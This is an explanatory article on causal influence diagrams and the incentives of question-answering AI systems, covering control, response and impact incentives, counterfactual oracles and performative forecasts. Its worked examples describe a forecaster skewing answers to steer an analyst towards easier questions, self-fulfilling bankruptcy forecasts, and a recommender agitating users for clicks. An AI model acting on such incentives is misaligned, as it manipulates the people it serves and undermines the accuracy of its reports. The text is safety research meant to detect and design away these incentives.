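# Causal influence diagrams and the incentive of question-answering AI to steer later questions

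## Two ways to score an answering system, and how to draw them

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. It shows what an agent decides, what information it has when it decides, what its decision affects, and which results count as its reward. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to work out what an AI system has an incentive to influence when it is trained in a given way. Here, the systems answer questions, and their answers can influence later questions.

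For example, an analyst at an investment firm might ask a forecasting system what a retailer's share price will be in a week. The analyst chooses the next question after reading the forecast. If the forecast is far below today's price, the analyst investigates further and asks for the retailer's share price on the day after its quarterly results, which is very hard to predict. If the forecast is close to today's price, the analyst moves on to something routine, such as a water company's share price next week. At the end of the week, the firm scores the forecast against the actual price and uses the score to train the system further while analysts keep using it.

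The system is the answerer, the analyst is the asker, and the actual price is the outcome.

### Why build a system that only answers

The literature calls such a system a question-answering system, a QA-system or an oracle. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes an oracle as a design that allows the AI no action except answering questions. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) includes ordinary supervised learning in this category. An image classifier, for example, takes a picture as its question and returns a label as its answer. The paper's more literal examples include a system that predicts stock prices for a trader, which is close to the case above.

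The proposal grew out of worry about AI that acts in the world to reach a long-term goal. *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 article on the idea, starts from a superintelligent system with flawed goals and great power to direct the future, and examines restricting it to answering questions as one way to control it. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues credit QA-systems with two safety advantages: they do not affect the world directly, and they do not plan for the long term. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) state the second advantage more cautiously in a companion paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, where they write that designers can build QA-systems to lack long-term goals.

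The cautious wording is better. The question-and-answer format does provide the first advantage, but only to a limited extent, because people read answers and act on them (a forecast can even help to bring about the outcome that makes it score well). The format does not provide the second, because it does not determine how far into the future results count in training.

In his 2008 essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a system that answers hard questions well must choose its answers from an enormous number of possibilities and plan how to get the knowledge it needs. It therefore involves a powerful optimisation process, even if nobody describes it as having goals. He suggested in passing that a naive design might fail by filling the universe with "tiny users asking tiny questions". He gave no mechanism for this, but it is easy to name a scoring rule that would favour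 a mild version of it.

### Per-question and cumulative scoring

Under per-question scoring, the answerer chooses each answer to maximise the reward for that question alone. Under cumulative scoring, it chooses each answer to maximise the sum of rewards over a run of questions, so an answer also gets credit for whatever it does to later scores. With Rᵢ for the reward on question i and n questions in the run, answer i maximises the expected value of

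- per-question: Rᵢ
- cumulative: Rᵢ + Rᵢ₊₁ + … + Rₙ

The two scoring methods differ in the quantity that training maximises. Adding up a month's scores for a report to managers does not make a firm's scoring cumulative unless training maximises that total.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, includes the same two objectives. Its discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight. Setting γ to 0 leaves only the immediate reward, which corresponds to per-question scoring, and setting it to 1 gives the plain sum. The paper's agents write code, review loan applications and push blocks around a grid, so applying the objectives to a chain of questions extends its work.

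Armstrong and O'Rourke use both scoring methods in a single paper. For an oracle that picks from a short list of harmless answers, they insist that the reward cover only the next output. Otherwise, they argue, the system might give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous in combination. Their other design earns reward only when nobody reads its answers, and for it they allow the scores for several questions to be added together. The difference makes sense because an unread answer cannot change what anybody asks next.

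The sum would favour easy questions because even the best forecast scores worse on average when the outcome is harder to predict. Suppose the reward is minus the squared error, −(Y − A)², where A is the forecast and Y the actual price. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention this as a common proper scoring rule, meaning that the answerer does best on average by reporting the value it expects. This assumes, for now, that the report does not itself affect the price. The best average score on any question is then minus the variance of the outcome, given what the answerer knows.

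Suppose the water company's price has a standard deviation of 1 dollar around the best forecast, and the retailer's price after its results has a standard deviation of 5 dollars. The best average score is then −1 on the water company question and −25 on the retailer question. Honest effort can't improve on −25, so the system can avoid that loss only by not getting the retailer question.

This 24-point gap gives the system a reason to change its first answer under cumulative scoring, but not under per-question scoring. A first forecast somewhat calmer than the evidence supports loses a few points on the first question, but it may gain more than it loses if it makes the analyst more likely to ask about the water company next. The first answer can also affect the outcomes being predicted in later questions, even if the questions stay the same. For instance, a forecast that steadies the market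 could make the retailer's price easier to predict the next time somebody asks.

### The notation

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues define a causal influence diagram as a directed graph without cycles (following the arrows never leads back to the start) with three kinds of node. A decision node is something the agent chooses. A utility node, or reward node, is a number the agent tries to make large. All other nodes are chance nodes, variables that the agent does not set itself but may affect.

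The meaning of an arrow depends on where it ends. An arrow into a chance node or a reward node represents causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, usually drawn as a dotted line. Information links show what the agent knows when it decides, and the decision can depend only on that information. A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way.

For the forecasting case, five letters are enough, each with the number of the question it belongs to.

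| Node | Kind | In the forecasting case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q | chance | the question the analyst asks |
| A | decision | the price the system forecasts |
| W | chance | the state of the market and of the analyst after the analyst has read the forecast |
| Y | chance | the actual price on the date in question |
| R | reward | the score |

For the first question, the arrow from Q₁ to A₁ is an information link, since the system sees the question before it answers. A₁ points to W₁ because the analyst reads the forecast and may trade on it. Q₁ and W₁ both point to Y₁ because the question determines whose price counts as the outcome, and the state of the world determines what that price is. A₁ and Y₁ both point to R₁ because the score compares the forecast with the outcome.

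The second question repeats the pattern, and two arrows join it to the first. W₁ → Q₂ says that the analyst's state of mind after the first answer shapes the next question. W₁ → W₂ says that the market carries on from where it was. Two directed paths now lead from the first answer to the second reward without passing through the second answer:

- A₁ → W₁ → Q₂ → Y₂ → R₂
- A₁ → W₁ → W₂ → Y₂ → R₂

The upper path represents influence over which question comes next, and the lower path represents influence over how that question turns out. If the answerer remembered the earlier exchange, the diagram would also need information links from Q₁ and A₁ to A₂.

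Everitt, Ortega and colleagues drew a single question in much the same way, but included the outcome in the state of the world. Farquhar and colleagues drew summed and one-step reward side by side for agents in general. The two-question diagram combines these ideas for forecasting and comes from neither paper.

Some of it is a matter of taste. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues note that a modeller is free to merge or split variables, and W could well become two nodes, one for the market and one for the analyst. The analyst also makes decisions in the ordinary sense, yet Q₂ is a chance node, because this diagram treats only the answerer as an optimiser. (Versions with several agents exist.)

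Under the rule in the same paper, a directed path should run from one variable to another exactly when changing the first from outside could affect the second. The arrow W₁ → Q₂ therefore belongs in the diagram only because this analyst picks the next question after reading the last answer. If the firm settled its list of questions on Monday morning, the arrow would have to be removed.

A policy is the rule that gives the answerer's answer, or the probabilities of its possible answers, for each thing it might observe. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of the reward nodes. Computing that sum requires the graph, the possible values of every node, and the probabilities that connect them. The graph alone is enough to determine, among other things, whether a control incentive (a reason to influence a variable for the sake of reward) or a response incentive (a reason to let a variable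 change the decision) could arise.

The definition adds up every reward node, so a diagram that marks both R₁ and R₂ as the answerer's rewards represents cumulative scoring. Per-question scoring needs a separate diagram for each answer. In the diagram for A₁, only R₁ is a reward node, and R₂ becomes an ordinary variable or is removed. The causal arrows that lead from the first answer towards the second question stay, because the analyst still reacts to the forecast in the same way, but the second score no longer counts towards what the first answer is meant to maximise.

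### From decision aid to prediction

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams in the 1970s to help people choose well, and the 2019 papers cite a 1984 chapter on them by Ronald Howard and James Matheson. The arrows in those diagrams did not have to be causal, but Everitt, Ortega and colleagues required all of them to be, in line with Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. They used the resulting diagrams to study what an AI system would benefit from observing or controlling. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) pointed out that their definitions were too broad, because they counted as incentives some events that the agent has no feasible way to bring about. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), combined the corrected definitions with the older theory.

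That last paper also describes how the purpose of the diagrams has changed. A decision analyst solves a diagram to tell a client which choice is best. In the newer work, training has already pushed a machine towards the best choice, so solving the diagram predicts what the machine will do.

Once a firm has trained a forecaster and put it to use, its parameters are frozen and it receives no more reward, so one could object that it no longer maximises anything. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues accept the premise and call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction". But they argue that the frozen system still acts *as if* it were optimising the reward it had during training, so one can still predict its behaviour from that reward. They call this the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for treating a system as an agent with aims because doing so predicts its behaviour well, whether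 or not any part of the hardware stores a quantity that corresponds to the aim.

The right diagram is therefore the one that describes the system's training. If the firm had trained its forecaster only on archived questions and prices, no answer could have changed a price or a later question, and the arrow A₁ → W₁ would be missing. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues say that a system trained by supervised learning keeps acting as if its answers had no effect on the outcome, even if they come to have one in use. But the forecaster in the running case continues training while analysts read its answers and react to them, so its diagram includes the arrow.

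The as-if reading has limits, some of which the same authors list. The diagram assumes an agent that "knows" the set-up it faces, because its designers built it for that set-up or earlier training prepared it. Errors of limited reasoning and inputs that an adversary has crafted to fool an imperfect system hardly show up in an analysis of a rational agent. A system that breaks or modifies itself may stop behaving like an agent at all. The prediction is therefore about a capable optimiser, and it is more trustworthy the better the learner is at finding whatever raises its reward. A forecaster too weak to pick up the connection between its own figures and the analyst's next question might behave the same under either scoring, and the graph would not show this.

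## Control and response incentives: definitions and graph tests

The arrows in a causal influence diagram do not show how strong an effect is, or whether it raises or lowers a variable. The agent's expected reward and incentives depend on those details. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) therefore defines incentives in a fuller model that includes them, then proves what can be inferred about incentives from the arrows alone.

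### From the diagram to a full model

The fuller model is a structural causal influence model, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"). The statistician Philip Dawid proposed it in 2002 under another name. It has four parts:

- a causal influence diagram in which every variable has finitely many possible values
- one background variable for each node, which stands for whatever the diagram leaves out
- a function for each node other than the decision, which determines the node's value from its background variable and its parents (the nodes with arrows into it)
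- a probability distribution over the background variables, which are independent of one another

All randomness comes from the background variables. Given a setting ε of these variables, every other value can be calculated. The decision has no function until the agent chooses a policy, which then serves as its function. Intervening on a variable replaces its function with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged.

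Everitt and colleagues use the example of a system that recommends posts to a user and earns reward for clicks. In a reduced version with three nodes, the post D affects the user's opinion O, and both affect the clicks U. Everitt and colleagues do not specify the functions, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Let D be 1 for a political post and 0 for an apolitical one. A political post agitates the user, so O = D, and the number of clicks is U = D + 3·O, with no background variables. A political post earns 4 clicks and an apolitical post earns none, so the only optimal policy is to always show the political post.

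### The control incentive

Does this system have an incentive to influence the user's opinion? The difference between 4 clicks and none doesn't settle it, because the post also affects clicks directly. The two effects have to come apart, and a nested counterfactual separates them. It is the reward that would follow if the decision changed only its effect through one variable. The calculation takes three steps:

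1. For a given ε, find the value that O would take if the decision were d. Call it O_d.
2. Go back to the agent's actual policy, with the same ε, but force O to take the value O_d.
3. Calculate the reward. This is U_{O_d}.

With an apolitical post (d = 0), the user's opinion would be 0. If the system shows the political post but the user's opinion stays at 0, the system gets 1 + 3·0 = 1 click. So three of the four clicks come through the user's opinion.

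Judea Pearl calls the average of such a difference a natural indirect effect. It combines two situations that can't both happen, since nobody sees a political post and also has the opinion that an apolitical post would have left. Critics object to such quantities because identifying them requires assumptions that no experiment can check, as Carey (2024) explains in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. The graph test avoids this problem because it doesn't require estimating the quantity.

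Everitt and colleagues define the control incentive for a model with a single decision. Write 𝒰 for the total reward and pa for what the agent has observed. There is a control incentive on a variable X, given pa, if every optimal policy π* satisfies

E_π*[ 𝒰_{X_d} | pa ] ≠ E_π*[ 𝒰 | pa ]

for some alternative decision d. The formula in *Agent Incentives* leaves the words "for some alternative decision" implicit, but Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) spell them out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. In the recommendation example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 4, so the system has a control incentive on the user's opinion.

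The definition requires the influence to change utility, but not to increase it. Suppose that agitated users click less, and U = 3·D − O. The political post is still the best choice and earns 2 clicks, but it would earn 3 if it left the user calm. The system therefore has a control incentive on opinion, although its actual influence on opinion reduces its clicks by one. Separate definitions cover whether an agent *intends* the influence.

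### The path test for control

The graph test for this incentive is short. A diagram with one decision admits a control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to a reward node by way of X:

D ⇢ X ⇢ U

Each dashed arrow stands for any number of ordinary arrows in a row, including none, so X can be the reward node itself. "Admits" means that at least one model with this graph has the incentive.

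The proof has two halves. In the first, Everitt and colleagues prove soundness, meaning that a diagram without such a path never has the incentive. If no path runs from D to X, changing the decision doesn't change X, whatever the values of the background variables, so forcing X to take the value X_d changes nothing. If no path runs from X to a reward node, forcing X to take another value doesn't change the reward. In both cases 𝒰_{X_d} equals 𝒰, so their expected values are also equal.

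To prove completeness, they show that every diagram with such a path has the incentive in at least one model. The same construction works for every such diagram, using a path from D through X to a reward node and a decision of 0 or 1. Each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and every variable off the path is always 0. (Extra arrows don't matter, because a function can ignore some of its parents.) The reward then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a reward of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had after a decision of 0, the variables after it would copy that 0 and the reward would be 0. The two sides of the definition therefore differ, so the model has a control incentive on X.

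Because both halves hold, any test that could correctly rule out more cases would need information about the functions as well as the graph.

The full recommendation diagram has five nodes. The user's original opinions affect a model of those opinions, which the system consults before it chooses posts. They also affect the opinions that the user holds after reading the posts, which the diagram labels "influenced user opinions". The posts affect the influenced opinions too, and clicks depend on both. The path

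posts → influenced opinions → clicks

passes the test, so the diagram admits a control incentive on influenced opinions, as well as on clicks. It admits none on the original opinions or on the model of them, because no path leads there from the posts.

Everitt and colleagues suggest that the incentive might do harm because emotional users' clicks may be easier to predict, so a system could earn more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. A forecaster that calms an analyst down to get an easier question would be using the same kind of path.

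The proposed remedy is to change the reward from real clicks to the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. No arrow then leads from influenced opinions to the reward, so the control incentive on them is gone. The system still has a control incentive on predicted clicks, so it still has a reason to choose posts that the user would like. However, the click model must accurately predict what the user would click on with their original opinions, and it will fail to do so if it has learned the effects of earlier posts on users' opinions.

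A diagram can also fit all the statistics and still be wrong about incentives. Suppose X always copies the decision. There is a control incentive on X if the reward copies X, but not if the reward copies the decision directly. Under any policy, the three variables take the same values either way, so no record of decisions and rewards could distinguish the two cases. Everitt and colleagues use a similar pair of diagrams to show why every arrow has to be causal.

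### Which observations are worth using

The test for a response incentive needs one more tool, because an agent may observe things that are no use to it. In the other example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. Race affects which high school an applicant attended, the high school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their grade at university. The model sees the applicant's high school and gender and predicts a grade. Its reward is accuracy, which depends on the predicted and actual grades. In this hypothetical group of students, gender has no effect on grades.

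High school is clearly useful for the prediction and gender is not. The general method for reaching such conclusions is d-separation, a rule for reading off the graph which variables can carry information about each other. It considers every path between two variables, including paths that go against the direction of some arrows. A set of known variables blocks a path if any of these conditions holds:

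- The path passes through a known variable M in a chain (→ M →) or a fork (← M →).
- The path passes through a collider (→ M ←), and neither M nor anything downstream of M is known.
- One end of the path is itself in the known set.

If the known variables block every path between X and Y, they d-separate X from Y, so learning X gives no further information about Y.

Knowing the value of a collider opens a path, although knowing a variable normally blocks one. Accuracy is a collider between the predicted grade and the actual grade. If someone knows that the prediction was exactly right, they can infer the grade from the prediction, even if the two were independent beforehand.

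An observation is nonrequisite if the decision and the agent's other observations d-separate it from all the rewards downstream of the decision. Otherwise it is requisite. To check gender, treat high school and the predicted grade as known. Two paths lead from gender to accuracy:

- gender → predicted grade → accuracy
- gender → predicted grade ← high school → education → grade → accuracy

The predicted grade is known, so it blocks the upper path, which is a chain through it. On the lower path the predicted grade is a collider, so knowing it opens the path at that point, but high school is a known fork and blocks the path. Gender is therefore nonrequisite. To test high school, we treat gender and the predicted grade as known. The path high school → education → grade → accuracy contains neither, so it is open and high school is requisite.

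Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the minimal reduction of the diagram. Here, the deletion removes the link from gender to the predicted grade and keeps the one from high school.

### The response incentive

A policy responds to a variable X if some intervention on X would change the decision for at least one setting of the background variables. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits a response incentive on a chance node X if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision.

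In the grade example, the path race → high school → predicted grade survives in the minimal reduction, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race but not on gender. The system never observes race, but high school depends on race and is useful for predicting the grade. If the university withholds the applicant's high school from the system, the path and the incentive both disappear.

A response incentive exists only if every optimal policy responds to the variable. Suppose a grade predictor uses gender to choose between two equally good predictions. That policy would be optimal, but so would others that ignore gender, so there is no response incentive. Everitt and colleagues connect this to counterfactual fairness, a standard under which changing a person's race or gender would not change the decision about them. They prove that all optimal policies violate the standard for a given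 attribute exactly when that attribute has a response incentive. In other settings, a response incentive is desirable. For instance, an AI system with a shutdown button should respond to it.

The proof of soundness replaces any optimal policy with one that always acts as though the nonrequisite observations had some fixed value. The new policy depends only on the requisite observations, and it does just as well because the nonrequisite ones carry no further information about reward. If no path in the minimal reduction leads from X to the decision, changes to X do not affect what the new policy does, so at least one optimal policy does not respond to X.

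To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues construct a matching game. In its simplest form, a hidden variable S is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the reward is S·D, so the agent must choose D to match S. It observes W = X·S. Normally X is 1, so W equals S and the agent earns 1 every time. If an intervention sets X to 0, W is always 0 and carries no information about S, so no policy has an expected reward above 0. If the agent's decisions had stayed the same, it would still have earned 1, so they must have changed. Every optimal policy therefore responds to X.

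Some graphs connect the observation to the reward only through colliders. For these graphs, the construction uses several hidden signs, and the agent's other observations show whether neighbouring signs match. The agent can then work out the sign it needs by multiplying everything it observes.

### What an agent would like and what it can do

Two older concepts from decision analysis are easy to confuse with these incentives. A variable has value of information if the agent could do better by observing it before deciding, and value of control if the agent could do better by setting it. Carey illustrates both with a game in which a player earns 1 for guessing correctly how a fair coin has landed. The player can expect 0.5 without seeing the coin, and 1 after either seeing it or choosing how it lands, so both values are 0.5.

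But the player cannot see the coin or choose how it lands. No arrow runs between the coin and the guess in either direction, so by the graph tests there is no response or control incentive on the coin.

To test for value of information on X, add a link from X to the decision and check whether X is requisite. (This works only for variables that are not downstream of the decision, since otherwise the new link would create a cycle.) For value of control, the definition compares the best expected reward with and without the power to choose the function for X:

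max_π E_π[𝒰] < max_{π, g} E_π[𝒰_g]

where g is the function that replaces the original one. A diagram admits positive value of control on X if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a reward.

The worked examples show that value of information can differ from a response incentive, and value of control from a control incentive. When the grade predictor can see the applicant's high school, race has no value of information because it adds nothing to what the school already reveals, but the diagram still admits a response incentive on race. If the university hides the school, race would be useful to know, but an optimal predictor has no way to respond to it. In the recommendation example, the user's original opinions admit value of control, since the system might do better with a user who had held different opinions from the start. They admit no control incentive, because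 no post can change what the user thought before reading it.

In their 2019 paper, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues called positive value of control an "intervention incentive" and positive value of information an "observation incentive". Their tests for these two quantities were correct, but the quantities were too broad to predict behaviour. Carey and colleagues give two examples. A chess program would gain if the other player resigned at once, so under the 2019 definition it has an intervention incentive on that resignation, although it can't make the other player resign. A pilot likewise has an observation incentive on altitude even when the plane's altitude sensors have failed and nobody can repair them. Carey and colleagues introduced control and response incentives, which exclude both cases.

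In 2021, *Agent Incentives* changed the terms again. It went back to the decision analysts' names for the older quantities, lengthened "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive", and replaced "compatible with an incentive" with "admits an incentive".

| Concept | What it asks about X | Graph test | Name in 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of information | Could the agent do better by observing X? | X is requisite after adding the link X → D | Observation incentive |
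| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy respond to X? | X ⇢ D in the minimal reduction | None |
| Value of control | Could the agent do better by setting X? | X ⇢ U in the minimal reduction | Intervention incentive |
| Control incentive | Does the decision affect expected reward by way of X? | D ⇢ X ⇢ U | None |

### Impact incentives

Control incentives exclude side effects. If a variable has no path to the reward, there is no control incentive on it, even if the agent changes it every time it acts optimally. A June 2025 revision of the 2020 paper, now titled *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, added a concept that also covers side effects. A chapter of the same title in Carey's thesis gives the definition and its test.

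The definition of an impact incentive uses a baseline policy (such as always showing apolitical posts), a measure of distance between values of the variable, and a threshold c. An impact incentive exists if every optimal policy, in at least some circumstances, leaves the variable more than c away from where the baseline would have left it.

A small change to the recommendation example shows the difference. Suppose clicks depend only on the post (U = D), which still agitates the user (O = D). The optimal policy still shows the political post and agitates the user. Forcing O back to 0 would not reduce clicks, so there is no control incentive on opinion. But O is 0 under the baseline and 1 under every optimal policy, so there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 1. Carey describes a realistic version in which persuasive videos change what users want, although users would have clicked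 on those videos anyway.

A diagram admits an impact incentive on X if and only if X and some reward node are both downstream of the decision. No path has to connect X to the reward. If the decision cannot reach X, all policies leave X the same. If it cannot reach any reward, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which is at distance zero from itself. To prove that these conditions are sufficient, Carey again uses copying. The decision's value is copied along one path to X and along another to the reward, so an agent that earns the reward also changes X.

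Every diagram that admits a control incentive on a chance variable therefore also admits an impact incentive on it, but the converse does not hold. The impact incentive is the more useful concept when the change itself is the harm. If agitation makes people worse off, it matters little whether the system gains reward from it. The control incentive is more useful for predicting how the change will respond to the reward. When an agent has a control incentive, its reward depends on what happens to the variable, so a more capable agent may find more effective ways to influence it. The agent has no such reason to influence a variable that it changes only as a side effect.

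### What a diagram that "admits" an incentive does and does not show

The graph tests can rule out an incentive but cannot establish one. If the required path is missing, no choice of functions or probabilities can produce the incentive, so there is no need to measure how strong the effects are. For example, if the firm in the forecasting case fixes its questions in advance, the forecaster cannot have a control incentive on which question comes next, however easily its forecasts sway the analyst.

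If the path is present, the incentive is possible, but the actual system may not have it. The copying construction proves only that *some* model with the graph has the incentive, and that model may differ greatly from the real one. In the original recommendation example, suppose that agitation makes the user click more on news and less on recipes, by equal amounts. The path from posts through opinion to clicks would still exist, but the two effects would cancel, so there would be no control incentive on opinion.

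An exact cancellation like that seems unlikely, so a path may nearly always mean an incentive, but Carey notes that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows it. Carey suggests that an argument similar to one from the theory of d-separation might work. In that theory, variables that are d-connected (that is, not d-separated) are dependent in almost all models with the graph. The argument may not carry over easily because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, a variable can be statistically related to the reward without changing the reward's expected value or the best that a policy can achieve.

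Even when a missing path rules out an incentive, an optimal policy may still respond to gender for no reason, or change a user's opinion as a side effect. The conclusion also depends on the diagram being correct. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that one variable has no direct effect on another, so a designer who overlooks a real effect can apply a valid theorem and wrongly conclude that there is no incentive. Everitt and colleagues reply that many of the causal relations follow from the designer's choices about the agent and its objective, which makes them easier to know than causal relations usually are. This reply is more convincing for the arrows into the reward, which the designer writes, than for the arrows that run through a user's opinions or an analyst's state of mind.

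The tests also do not measure how strong an incentive is. Two forecasters could have identical diagrams, yet cumulative scoring might shift one forecast by a cent and the other by several dollars.

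## What a single scored question gives the answerer reason to influence

With one question, the forecasting diagram has a single reward, R, which depends on the forecast A and the outcome Y. The answerer can have a control incentive on Y only if a directed path leads from A through Y to R. In their 2019 survey of safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues diagrammed three ways to score an answering system, and only one of the diagrams contains such a path.

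### Outcomes that no answer can change

In supervised learning, the correct answers come from a source that the system cannot affect. The diagram's arrows are Q → A, Q → Y, A → R and Y → R, and they mean the same as in the forecasting case. The only arrow out of A goes to R, so the path test rules out a control incentive on the outcome. The answerer can raise its reward only by matching an outcome that is already fixed. Theorem proving has the same structure, since a program can check a proposed proof.

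*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) examines language models trained to forecast yes-or-no news events that had already resolved. Although the training used reinforcement learning, the supervised-learning diagram still applies because no forecast could alter an event that was over. The study compared five rewards, all strictly proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets the highest expected score only by reporting its true probability. The trained forecasters still performed differently, so finite training did not lead to the same result despite the shared incentive.

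A proper scoring rule has this property only if the report does not affect the outcome. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) calls this condition action-neutrality and gives three ways to meet it. The score can be based on a list of what would happen under every possible action, a proxy measured before the report, or an outcome that depends on a decision made before anyone reads the report.

Everitt and colleagues expect a system trained on settled questions to ignore its own influence even once people act on its answers. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, is less sure, and lists this situation among four ways a model could come to exploit its influence without any training signal for doing so. Testing a model on archived questions cannot resolve the disagreement, because its answers cannot influence those outcomes, and a model that would exploit influence if it had any gives the same answers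 there as one that reports its honest expectation.

### Answers that people read first

Now suppose that the firm's analysts trade on the forecast before the week is over. This adds the arrow A → W and completes the path

A → W → Y → R

The diagram now admits a control incentive on the state of the world and on the outcome. In Everitt and colleagues' example of a self-fulfilling answer, a trusted system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. Investors lose confidence, the company goes bankrupt, and the system earns full reward for an accurate answer.

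An answer can also make itself false. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a forecast of rising Covid infections that leads a government to impose social distancing, which prevents the infections. (A "performative" forecast is one that affects what it forecasts.) In the paper's simplified version, the government imposes distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections is above ½, and distancing always works. A forecast above ½ then guarantees few infections, and any other forecast guarantees many, so no forecast can be correct. Under squared error, the best forecast is ½, although many infections are then certain.

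There is some experimental evidence that predictions can change what people do. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), people chose between taking one box and taking two in each of five rounds. After each round they learned an AI's prediction, their own choice and the outcome. When the AI always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose over the rounds because people changed their behaviour, but when it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed fairly stable. The AI followed a fixed rule and learned nothing during the task, so the experiment is evidence that predictions influence later choices, but not that the AI had an incentive to use that influence.

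### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong's counterfactual oracle keeps the questions and changes which answers earn reward. In the companion paper on agent incentives, Everitt and colleagues describe it as a system with two modes. After the asker submits a question, a biased coin selects one of them:

- **Read mode.** People read the answer, and the reward is 0 whether or not the answer turns out to be right.
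- **Reward mode.** Nobody reads the answer. A machine waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and pays the reward.

Neither mode contains the full path from A through W to the reward. In read mode the arrow A → W is present, but nothing affects the reward. In reward mode the score depends on the answer and the outcome, but the arrow A → W is missing. The system has to answer without knowing which mode it is in. If it knew it was in read mode, it would have no reason to give a good answer, because every answer would earn the same reward.

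Armstrong and O'Rourke call the hiding of an answer an erasure event, E. Let I_E be 1 when an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and let S be a proper scoring rule. The reward is

R = I_E · S(Y, A)

Only erasures contribute to the expected reward, so the best answer is E(Y | E), the expected outcome given that nobody reads the answer. Erasures can be rare, because their probability scales every answer's expected score equally and so does not change which answer is best.

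The survey paper puts both modes into one picture, called a twin network, which takes three steps to draw:

1. Draw the actual world, where the answer affects W and W affects Y.
2. Draw a second copy, W′ and Y′, with the same question and the same background conditions but no arrow from A. This is the world in which nobody reads the answer.
3. Let the reward compare A with Y′ instead of Y.

The diagram admits no control incentive on the actual outcome Y, because Y has no path to the reward R. It also admits none on the counterfactual outcome Y′, which has a path to the reward but which the answer cannot affect. By the test in Carey's thesis, it does admit an impact incentive on Y, because Y and R are both downstream of the answer. A counterfactual oracle could still bankrupt a company by forecasting its bankruptcy, but it would have reason to make that forecast only if the company was expected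 to fail without anyone hearing it.

This protection makes published predictions less accurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, each company made a fixed profit. When people saw it, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 with no forecast made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network learned only from predictions that were erased before anyone read them, and its error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones. By the same formula, a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but the training did not reward that forecast.

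*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) makes this a general objection. Anyone who has read the answer is no longer in the world it describes, so if the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the forecast is about the wrong world. The objection is strongest where published forecasts strongly affect outcomes, which is also where self-fulfilling answers are most worrying.

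The design also restricts what the asker can do. The reward mode works only if there is a real outcome to check the answer against, so a question about whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment even when the answer is hidden. After an answer is erased, the asker must not put the same question to a second oracle. If the first oracle anticipated that, it would predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

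### An example with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the system reports a probability p that a retailer's shares will end the week higher. An optimistic forecast leads investors to buy, so the actual probability is 0.4 + 0.4p. The reward is 1 minus the squared error (Y − p)², where Y is 1 if the shares end the week higher and 0 if they don't.

A report is self-consistent if it equals the event's probability once people have read it. Here p = 0.4 + 0.4p, which gives p = 2/3. To find the report with the highest reward, write f for the event's probability. The average reward is

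1 − f(1 − p)² − (1 − f)p² = 0.6 + 0.4p − 0.2p² = 0.8 − 0.2(1 − p)²

which is highest at p = 1.

| Report | Probability after people read it | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.600 |
| 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.728 |
| 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.778 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.800 |

The system earns the highest average reward by reporting a probability of 1 for an event that then happens only 80% of the time. The average reward can be written as 1 − f(1 − f) − (p − f)², where f(1 − f) is the variance of the outcome and (p − f)² is the penalty for a wrong probability. Moving the report from 2/3 to 1 adds a penalty of 0.04, but it makes the outcome easier to predict, which cuts the variance by more than that, from 0.222 to 0.16.

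The system meets the definition of having a control incentive on the outcome. If the report stays at 1 but the event has the probability it would have had after a report of 0, the average reward falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Since 1 is the only optimal report, the condition holds for every optimal policy.

If the event has a 40% chance when nobody reads a forecast, a counterfactual oracle would report 0.4. Once people had read that report, the event's probability would be 0.56, so the published answer would be off by 16 percentage points. That is not much better than the 20-point error of the report that maximises the ordinary reward. But unlike an oracle given the ordinary reward, the counterfactual oracle has no reason to push the share price in either direction.

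### Scoring rules for forecasts that change the outcome

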